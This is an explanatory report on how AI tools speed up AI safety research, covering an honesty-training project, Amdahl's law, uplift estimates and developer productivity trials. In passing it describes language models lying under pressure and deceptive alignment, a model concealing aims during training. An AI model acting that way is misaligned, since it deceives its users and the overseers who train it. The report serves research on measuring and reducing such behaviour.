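# Engineering throughput and conceptual progress as measures of the speed of AI safety research

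## The stages of a safety research project and two meanings of speed

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. It is a branch of AI safety, which also covers misuse and security. Much alignment research resembles laboratory science. Researchers take a language model (a program that has learned to write by training on large amounts of text), train it further, and measure how its behavior changes. Other alignment research is closer to philosophy and proceeds mainly by argument.

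AI now does much of the laboratory work. Agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks over many steps, write programs, start experiments and fix what breaks. The AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that, as of May, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up research to the same degree, because every project has stages that involve little code. If those stages take as long as before, they limit how much faster the whole project can go.

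### One project from question to conclusion

One safety research question is whether further training can make a small language model more honest. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied a version of this question as one of ten such problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open model small enough to retrain in half an hour. Agents running on Claude proposed and tested the training methods, but a human team would have gone through much the same steps.

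The researchers first defined deception as a model stating something it privately knows to be false when someone puts it under pressure. To measure it, they then chose MASK, a public benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. They kept a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, hidden from the agents so that they could later see whether an improvement carried over to unfamiliar situations. Before admitting any benchmark, they read about 25 of its items and 25 model responses by hand, partly to make sure that a bad answer showed the behavior in question rather than a misunderstanding of the test. They also excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model scored close to zero, since a score that low may mean that the model lacks some ability.

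Then came the methods. Each was a program that trained Gemma for about thirty minutes on one graphics processor, after which a separate program scored the result. The score was the share of the distance to perfection that the method had covered:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.85 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 would have closed 0.45/0.6, or 75 percent, of the gap to the maximum. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. The agents submitted 163 methods for deception, and the best closed 82 percent of the gap.

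The researchers then had to work out what the 82 percent meant. They tried the leading methods on DeceptionBench, on a Gemma model 4.5 times the size, and in simulated conversations where another AI model tried to draw out lies, and the improvement held up in each. They also checked for harm to the model's other abilities. The model trained against deception lost around ten points on a test of following instructions. It passed the check anyway because the loss was within the statistical margin, and Chen and colleagues concede that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that the model's abilities are unchanged. Someone still has to decide whether a more honest model is worth that loss.

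### Six phases, and who could do them

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, sorts more than sixty AI research tasks into six categories. It takes its name from a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks in each. Epoch had leading AI companies in mind, and most of their work is not safety research. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts safety research as part of AI R&D, and the categories fit the honesty project fairly well. The descriptions in the second column below follow OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses Epoch's list to classify the work OpenAI gives to agents.

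| Phase | What it covers | In the honesty project | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Taking up deception; picking a model with room to improve | Judgment |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Defining deception; choosing benchmarks; thinking up training methods | Judgment, with some execution |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the training programs and assembling their data | Execution |
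| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware | Training Gemma 163 times and scoring each result | Execution |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, outside work | Working out whether the gain is real and what it cost | Judgment, with some execution |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing the paper; releasing the code | Both |

Execution here means carrying out a step after someone has fixed its goal and its standard of success. Judgment means choosing the goal or the standard, or deciding what a result is worth. The labels in the last column are only a rough guide, and neither Epoch nor OpenAI uses them. They are similar to Anthropic's distinction between engineering, which is writing code and looking after training runs, and research, which is deciding what experiments to run, interpreting them and choosing what to try next.

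The judgment phases depend on what people in the field often call research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve more time. Epoch divided the tasks that require taste more finely than the others because people seem to disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

The rough guide breaks down within a phase. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and reliably agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may differ. They class writing code for an experiment as crisp, but point out that work that appears crisp involves many small decisions. An agent that looks for bad behavior in another model has to choose which behaviors to look for, build a setting that might provoke them, and interpret each transcript. The honesty project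 would involve such decisions too. If a model under pressure replies that it would rather not answer, a few lines in the scoring program determine whether that counts as honest. Whoever writes those lines during the Build phase is making a decision about what honesty means.

The phases also don't follow a strict sequence. In MIDAS's *2026 Journeys* (2026), a University of Michigan account of how researchers in many disciplines use AI, the research lifecycle has nine phases, and a problem in the seventh can originate in the first. This matters for speed because a mistake in the definition of deception would spoil every later run, however quickly the agents finished it.

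### Throughput without progress

Research speed can mean engineering throughput or conceptual progress. Engineering throughput is how much working code a team writes and how many experiments it runs in a given time. Conceptual progress is better questions, definitions, explanations and arguments, which change what researchers believe or do next.

Researchers can run experiments quickly without making conceptual progress. For example, a team might want a more honest model and measure honesty by the share of factual questions the model answers correctly. Before training, the model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. When prompts push it to say something false, it gives way on half of the questions it knows and tells 30 lies. After training, it knows 80 answers and still gives way on half, so it tells 40 lies. The accuracy score has risen by 20 points, but the model lies more often.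 With good agents, the team could run a hundred such experiments in a week without bugs and learn a lot about teaching facts to language models, but it would make no progress on honesty.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) makes the general point that a model can be right most of the time and still claim more than it has grounds for, and that testing accuracy alone won't reveal this. Recognizing the difference between being accurate and having grounds for a claim takes no computing power, but it changes the value of all hundred experiments and shows the team what to measure next.

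There is more than one such distinction to find, so two teams could each report success against "lying" after studying different things. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, and warn that a fix for one may not work on the other. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies how to detect lies that a model is instructed to tell, on statements it otherwise answers correctly. It also tests the detectors on other types of lie, to learn whether they detect lying in general or only the type in the training data.

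Even with a sound measure, the result may need explaining. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a technique that adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes. On MASK, it raised the honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than Gemma, from 53.6 to 81.2 percent. The gains were largest where the model was lying about facts it knew or had just received, and smaller on questions about statistics. The model may have become more honest in general, to varying degrees, or the technique may affect something narrower that matters most for simple facts. More runs could help separate these explanations if someone first thinks of an experiment for which they predict different results. Throughput and conceptual progress support each other in this way, and the example of the hundred wasted experiments does not mean that experiments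 are usually a waste.

What AI adds is usually measured by one of two ratios, speedup or uplift. Speedup is the time a fixed piece of work takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. For example, an evaluation that took ten days to build and now takes two has a speedup of five. Uplift is the value of what a researcher produces with AI in a given time, divided by the value of what they produce without it in the same time. The team that mistook accuracy for honesty might have a speedup of ten on its experiments but an uplift of roughly one in its research on honesty. Companies can easily count code and experiments, but OpenAI itself cautions that such counts are hard to interpret because nobody is certain how they relate to research progress.

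### How people judge the work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research according to how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, they ask whether a precise metric has improved, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. In normal science, they ask looser questions, such as whether the experiment was a good one, whether the hypothesis fits the data, and what new predictions it makes. Carlsmith includes mathematics with normal science because people can reliably check a proof. In conceptual research, neither experiment nor proof can settle the question when someone needs an answer, so people have to think and argue about it. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

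The division is based on how people check the work, regardless of the talent that went into it. Carlsmith does not class Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was an enormous conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

On this scheme the honesty project belongs in two places. The search for a higher score on MASK is number-go-up work. It is also an outcome-gradable problem, a term that Anthropic researchers use for a problem on which a program can score success automatically against a measure fixed in advance. Asking whether a higher score reflects more honesty is normal science, since each answer predicts something about how the model will behave in a new test. The project as a whole is therefore empirical alignment research: work on making AI systems behave as intended whose claims researchers can check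 mainly by experiment. Conceptual alignment research has the same aim, but experiment and formal proof cannot do most of the checking, and people must judge its claims by argument. (Whether normal science itself leans on conceptual work more than this suggests is a matter of dispute.)

Defining what it means for a model to have a goal is a conceptual project. Carlsmith's examples include attempts by Kenton and colleagues (2022) and by Garrabrant and colleagues (2021) to formalize agency. A first definition might be that a system has a goal if its behavior reliably brings about some outcome, but this would include a falling stone, which reliably reaches the ground. Requiring the system to find another route when something blocks the first excludes the stone, but language models remain difficult to classify. A model may pursue one end while playing a villain in a story and the opposite end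 in the next conversation, so it is unclear whether the goal belongs to the model or to the character. Requiring the same goal in every conversation would avoid that question, but could exclude a model that pursues something dangerous only in certain circumstances.

The Build and Run phases of this project are almost empty. An agent could produce a hundred candidate definitions in an afternoon, but the researcher would have no program to rank them and would have to think through them. Carlsmith considers humanity's record at judging such work fairly weak, with disagreements that last a very long time, although he grants that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as a good argument. He also notes that the boundary between conceptual and empirical work moves. Researchers once discussed deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while it conceals other aims)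 almost entirely in theory, but as models improved, they could test some of those ideas. A definition of goals that predicted how a model would act in a new setting might also move from theory to experiment.

### Human direction

Under human direction, people set the goals, correct the course and judge the results, while AI does much of the work in between. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it works this way, with agents carrying out well-defined research tasks while people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Epoch AI rates the automation of each task from 0 to 5, and human direction corresponds roughly to levels 3 and 4. At 3, the AI does large pieces of a task, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, and the person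 supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, the person has little or no role.

Under this arrangement, people spend their time at particular stages. In the honesty project, the agents could train and score around the clock, but the researchers had to define deception and read benchmark items at human speed. A faster agent would not have shortened that reading. A stage that limits the speed of the whole project because other stages wait for it is a bottleneck. Anthropic expects code review to become one if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

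A lab that intends to keep people in charge has reason to care which stage of a project is waiting on them. If a finished program waits two days for someone to approve a routine change, better automatic tests might remove the delay with little loss of control. But if someone needs those two days to work out whether MASK measures the right thing, cutting the delay gives up part of what Chan and colleagues call oversight, which means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Involving a person doesn't guarantee a good answer either, since Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment is systematically flawed on some of the hardest fuzzy tasks. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies record how researchers divide their time, reasoning that automation might free hours for oversight but might also produce more experiments and code than anyone has time to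 check.

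## How a gain at one stage changes the speed of the whole

Suppose, for illustration, that an empirical alignment project used to take 100 days: 10 for choosing the question and designing the experiments, 50 for coding, 20 for running the experiments and 20 for interpreting the results. If agents make the coding ten times faster, it takes 5 days and the whole project takes 55, a speedup of about 1.8. Even if the coding took no time, the other stages would still take 50 days, so the project's speedup could never be more than 2.

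The same calculation works for any project whose stages follow one another. A stage that took a share w of the old time and now goes s times faster takes w/s of the old total. Adding this up over all the stages gives the new duration as a fraction of the old one, and the speedup is its inverse:

speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

For the 100-day project, this comes to 1/(0.1 + 0.5/10 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 1/0.55. The formula is a version of Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that machines with many processors gain little if part of a program can only run one step at a time. In research, time spent waiting for someone's decision also counts as a stage.

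| | Choosing and designing | Coding | Running | Interpreting | Total days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding 10 times faster | 10 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Coding 20 times faster | 10 | 2.5 | 20 | 20 | 52.5 | 1.9 |
| Coding instant | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 2 |
| Coding 10 times faster, interpreting twice as fast | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 2.2 |

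Once coding is fast, speeding it up further saves little time. Going from a tenfold to a twentyfold speedup saves two and a half days, while doubling the speed of interpretation saves ten. Faster interpretation would also have saved ten days before AI, but those ten days are a larger share of the total now that it has fallen from 100 days to 55.

A conceptual project gains much less from the same tools. A researcher who is trying to define what it means for a model to have a goal might spend 80 days thinking, 10 coding small examples and 10 writing. Coding ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 91, a speedup of 1.1. To match the empirical project's speedup of 1.8, AI would also have to make the thinking 1.8 times faster.

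### Why people report larger gains

People who use AI often report more than this. Workers say they feel two to ten times as productive, according to *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026). Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. Some of these figures may be exaggerated, but a large one can also be right, because it depends on which tasks the person has in mind.

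A researcher used to divide 100 hours equally between coding and judgment. AI makes the coding ten times faster but doesn't speed up the judgment. The old tasks now take 5 hours of coding and 50 of judgment, which is a speedup of 1.8. But the researcher still works 100 hours, and if 50 of those hours still go to coding, they produce ten times as much code as before. Without AI, the new tasks would have taken 500 hours of coding and 50 of judgment, so the speedup on them is 5.5. Someone who estimates the speedup by asking how long this month's work would have taken without AI will get a number like 5.5.

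Uplift is a third measure, which compares the value of what the researcher produces with and without AI. METR (2026) argues that it normally lies between the speedup on old tasks and the speedup on new ones. With AI, the researcher could repeat the old mix of tasks and produce 1.8 times as much of everything. If they prefer a different mix, it is presumably worth at least as much to them, so the uplift is at least 1.8. Without AI, they could have done the new mix at 1/5.5 of its current scale. They chose the old mix instead, so the old output was worth at least 1/5.5 of the new, and the uplift is at most 5.5.

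Cunningham and Whitfill prove the inequality assuming that people divide their time to get the most value from it, and that doubling every output doubles the value. The result is an old one in the economics of price indices, where the same difficulty arises when shoppers respond to a price change by buying different things. The inequality can fail in practice because people divide their time according to how much they believe AI helps, and they may be wrong. They may also spend weeks on a tool that is slow now because they expect to get better at it.

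Where the uplift falls between the two limits depends on how useful extra code is without extra judgment. In METR's examples, value is the square root of the product of the two outputs. The table applies this rule to a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, and its first two rows correspond to those examples.

| Coding speedup | Speedup on old tasks | Uplift | Speedup on new tasks |
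|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 50.5 |

The choice of measure hardly matters when the gain in coding speed is small, but it matters a great deal when the gain is large. The square-root rule also gives generous estimates at the bottom of the table, since it implies that a hundred times as much code with no more judgment makes research ten times as valuable.

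METR's researchers call a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two writers began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app took minutes instead of months. He had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. If such tasks make up much of the new list, the speedup on new tasks can exceed the uplift by any factor.

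### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated the uplift this would imply for a researcher if AI helped only with the code.

The calculation needs a measure of how well code can stand in for the rest of the work. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, as with left and right shoes, and at high values one readily replaces the other. If coding took a share β of the old time and now goes g times faster, and if researchers divide their time well, the uplift U is

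U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches U = g^β, which is the square-root rule when β is one half. With that β and coding ten times faster, the uplift is 1.8 under Amdahl's law and 3.2 under the square-root rule. The results differ because only the square-root rule assumes that extra code is useful when judgment stays the same.

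Anthropic published the rise in the amount of code, M, but not g. M also depends on how researchers rearranged their time. Kwa shows that M = g^σ / U^(σ−1), so for any σ one can calculate both g and U from M = 8. He sets β to one half.

| σ | Implied coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
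| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Given an eightfold rise in code output, the uplift depends little on how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have shifted their time away from coding, so coding must have become enormously faster to produce eight times the output. That leaves a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will have shifted their time toward coding, so a modest gain per hour explains the eightfold rise.

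That these effects cancel so neatly is a coincidence. Near σ = 1, a small increase in σ changes the logarithm of U at the rate

β(1 − β)·[(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4, and eight happens to be close to that. If Anthropic's code output had grown a hundredfold instead, the bracket would be about seventy times as large, and the estimate would depend heavily on σ.

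The eightfold figure also counts against the strictest reading of Amdahl's law. If every project needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of judgment, instant coding would let researchers finish twice as many projects and so write at most twice as much code. Values of σ around 0.3 are unlikely too, since Anthropic's researchers would then spend under 4 percent of their time coding. Kwa concludes that σ is at least 0.5. But this conclusion assumes the extra code was worth writing because researchers chose to write it, and some may write code because it has become more fun.

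The result is much less robust to β. A β of one half is roughly the median of the values that people Kwa asked found reasonable, and he has substantial doubts about it. Under the rule U = M^β, producing eight times as much code gives an uplift of 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if β is 0.7. For the conceptual project, where coding took a tenth of the time, the rule gives an uplift of 1.2.

A line of code today may be worth less than a line in 2023. If AI speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes are serious, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, and an uplift of about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains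 much more of the increase than this, because output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level within two quarters, and AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks the note relies too heavily on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, and the same rule gives an uplift of 1.6, compared with Kwa's own central estimate of about 2.5. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time, since a higher share of time spent coding would suggest a higher σ.

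### When the stages depend on each other

The stages of real research projects overlap, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that they run one after another, each with a fixed amount of work. A researcher can write code for one project while another project's experiments run. The 100-day project contains 80 days of human work and 20 of machine time, so a researcher who always has a second project to work on could finish one every 80 days before AI, and one every 35 days once coding is ten times faster. That is 2.3 times as many projects, even though each still takes at least 55 days. If agents write the code without supervision, the researcher's part shrinks to 30 days of choosing and interpreting, and the researcher can finish 2.7 times as many projects as before AI. But if a lab's machines were already busy around the clock, faster coding doesn't increase the number of finished projects, because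 the extra experiments have to wait for a machine.

Quick experiments can also replace some careful thought. Perhaps much of the 20 days of interpretation went into arguing about why a method worked, and a few control experiments would settle the question. If these experiments add 3 days of coding, run alongside the others on spare machines, and cut interpretation to 10 days, the project takes 48 days, a speedup slightly greater than the supposed maximum of 2.

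How far this can go is uncertain. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of software development, estimates σ between AI-generated code and human review at only 0.25. If coding took half the old time, the formula above would cap the uplift at about 2.5 however fast coding became, while Kwa's minimum of 0.5 would cap it at 4. Reviewing code isn't the same as judging research, so the 0.25 may not apply to research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick the low-hanging apples. Once the agent has found the easy improvements, further trials bring less. More trials also don't help a team that measures the wrong thing, like the one that took accuracy for honesty.

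Faster coding also changes which projects people choose. Before AI, the empirical and the conceptual project each took 100 days. Now they take 55 and 91, so a team could complete about 1.7 empirical projects in the time one conceptual project takes. A team that responds by shifting toward empirical projects may do less conceptual work than it did before AI, even though no stage of that work has become slower. Its output would still look impressive when measured by the number of papers or experiments.

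More parallel work does little to speed up a chain of insights in which each depends on the one before. If a project needs four such insights and each takes ten days of thought, a hundred agents working in parallel will still need 40 days unless they can prepare for later steps in advance. When each step has three known possible outcomes, they could work through all 81 sequences and discard 80. But they can't prepare for an outcome that nobody has listed, and new distinctions and definitions are often outcomes of this kind. Kwa separates serial uplift, which is like having every researcher work faster, from parallel uplift, which is like having more researchers. His figure of 2.8 is for serial uplift, and matching its effect by adding researchers would take a larger increase.

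For judgment, the most important assumption in Amdahl's law is that speeding up one stage leaves the work at the other stages unchanged. Choosing and designing experiments took 10 of the 100 days, so under this assumption even instant choices would save only 10 days. But if a researcher with good taste needs half as many experiments to reach the same conclusion, the coding, running and interpreting fall from 90 days to 45. The project then takes 55 days, the same as if coding were ten times faster. With both improvements, it takes 32.5 days, a speedup of 3.1. A stage's share of the time is therefore a poor guide to how much better decisions at that stage would speed up the project.

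### Labor, experiment compute and taste in two formal models

Two formal models of research across the AI industry describe work that makes AI more capable, and neither has a term for safety. But both specify how labor, judgment and experiment compute (the computing power available for experiments) combine, which is also a question for safety research.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts how AI might automate its own development. A critic had responded to the group's earlier scenario of very fast progress, AI 2027, with an essay titled *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The newer model treats coding and research taste separately. Coding labor and experiment compute determine how many experiments a company runs, taste determines how much it learns from each one, and research effort is the product of the two.

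In this model, the gain from faster coding is limited because labor and experiment compute are slight complements, so adding one without the other brings diminishing returns. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* plots a formula of this type, with computing power fixed and σ at about 0.83. Ten times the labor then gives 2.8 times the output, and no amount of labor gives more than 32 times. Compute doesn't limit the gain from taste in this way, because taste multiplies the value of however many experiments the company can run. AI Futures Project therefore expects coding automation to matter less over time, and the fastest simulated accelerations to come from improvements in taste alone. Those accelerations depend on taste improving faster than new ideas become harder to find.

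This result depends on the multiplication, which would overstate the value of taste if researchers need many experiments to develop good judgment, or if what they learned on last year's models applies poorly to this year's. The model also omits the possibility that companies with abundant labor could move to research that needs less computing power, which would make faster coding more valuable. AI Futures Project says that only some of the numbers come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Improvements to the model, mostly in how it represents partial automation, pushed the group's median date for full coding automation three to five years later and changed its views more than the new evidence did.

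Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed itself up without any growth in human labor or computing power. They combine human researchers, AI labor and experiment compute into a single quantity called research effort. Progress then accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

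Each number is roughly the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. They put the last number at 6.5, measuring capability with an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

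They spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9 percent a point, below the threshold of 15 percent. They consider the fourfold figure too high, and a lower one would put the result even further below the threshold. The more serious weakness is that 9 percent is an average over more than a year. They think the gain per point has been rising, so the latest points could be worth more than 15 percent. METR (2026) describes the calibration as very loose and calls the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

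Research taste would affect that link. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of taste as one reason human labor might become a bottleneck, but the calibration has no separate number for taste, and they leave modeling it to future work. The threshold therefore can't show whether agents would reach it by coding faster or by choosing better experiments.

Another uncertainty in the model is how far labor can make up for a shortage of compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but the 2026 paper, which both co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. Under this rule, a researcher uplift of 2.8 speeds up a company's research by a factor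 of only 1.8 if its computing power stays the same.

Amdahl's law also applies within the larger model. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that depends on two algorithms, where total compute is the sum of what each uses and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the compute, improving that one can at most double the system's efficiency. Progress comes in a spurt and then stalls, unless AI starts to improve the other algorithm as well. They expect larger gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, than where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture.

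## Writing code: what the productivity studies measured

The tenfold speedup in coding that shortened the 100-day project was an assumption. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure the effect of AI on programming. Some timed developers on fixed tasks, some counted the code developers produced, and some followed that code until it reached users. Their results, together with Anthropic's own figures, range from a 19 percent slowdown to a 45-fold increase. The tools improved a great deal between the first study and the last, but much of the spread comes from what each study timed or counted.

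### A trial with early-2025 tools

Early experiments gave programmers set exercises. In one, people wrote a basic web server that had to pass automatic tests, and those with AI finished 56 percent faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) objected in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that such an exercise is unlike most programming and probably resembles much of the models' training data. In their own trial, at METR, developers did real work.

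Sixteen experienced open-source developers took part in the study. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, 246 tasks in all, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

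The outcome was the hours the developers reported spending on each task, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for. The tasks took two hours on average. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting one job into several could not make AI look more productive.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), which is a speedup of 0.84 in this report's terms. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. After reading a description of the study, economics experts predicted a cut of 39 percent and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent.

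To find out why, Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten. Many of the factors that seemed to matter were particular to this setting. For instance, only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. They therefore warned against applying the result to other programmers or later models.

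The slowdown result is now out of date, and the developers' mistaken beliefs about it matter more. Much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of how much AI helps them, and these developers thought AI had sped up their work on their own projects when it had slowed them down.

### Why the follow-up gave no reliable answer

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, and METR again chose at random which tasks they could use AI on. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR (2026) reported these figures in February and said they were probably a bad proxy for the real effect.

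By then many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and more of them declined to take part. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent told METR they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers don't submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each by hand, and AI cuts that by 5 percent. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. Across all ten, AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 19.2, a speedup of 2.9. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the trial covers only the other eight, which take 16 hours by hand and 15.2 with AI, a speedup of 1.05.

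*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this. The gain was 6 percent across the whole sample but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers presumably expected even larger time savings on the missing tasks.

Agents also made the timing unreliable. A developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how many hours the first task took. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR thinks developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than those in early 2025, and that its estimates are probably too low, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much faster. The bias is somewhat limited because only a minority of developers and tasks dropped out. But the developers who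 dropped out were probably the heaviest users of AI, whose speedup matters most for a forecast.

### Estimating the time without AI

If people won't work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) used 5,305 transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced with Anthropic's agent Claude Code in January 2026. METR used GPT-5 to estimate, from a compressed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message.

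The ratio of the two times ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds on how much more productive the staff became. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR collected, but most were too long. About 47 percent of one person's estimated hours were for work they wouldn't have done without AI. Counting ten-minute windows may add to the bias, since half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing isn't counted as time with AI. The person with the highest ratio averaged more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. The high ratio may reflect a real gain that METR's trials missed because they timed one task at a time, or the extra agents may have done less valuable work.

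METR has since applied a similar method to far more data. Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups each study roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. METR chose Claude Code sessions and compared how long people actually took with Claude's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. In METR's preliminary results, newer models gave a significant speedup over older ones. Claude's estimates also correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

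Anthropic's summary gives no figure for the speedup, and one can't be calculated from a correlation. If Claude estimated every task at twice its true length, its estimates would still correlate perfectly with the true lengths, but every speedup would be double the correct value. The outside researchers saw only categories and percentages, to protect users' privacy, so they could not check a doubtful estimate against the conversation it came from. Comparing models is safer than relying on the absolute speedup, because this kind of error would affect every model's figure alike.

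In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2, lower than the figures from the transcripts. These estimates again rely on the kind of judgment that the developers in the first trial got wrong.

### Twice as many pull requests at one company

Other studies count output instead of hours, often in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for others to review before they are merged into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

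In early 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the number was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. But some of that increase might have come without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred model is, in simplified form,

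log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + 0.11 × (uses AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + lines AI has written for them so far)

Starting to use AI therefore raised a developer's output by about 12 percent, and output rose further as the developer used AI more. At April 2026 usage, the last term was about 0.27. The total of 0.38 corresponds to 1.46 times as many pull requests, the main estimate.

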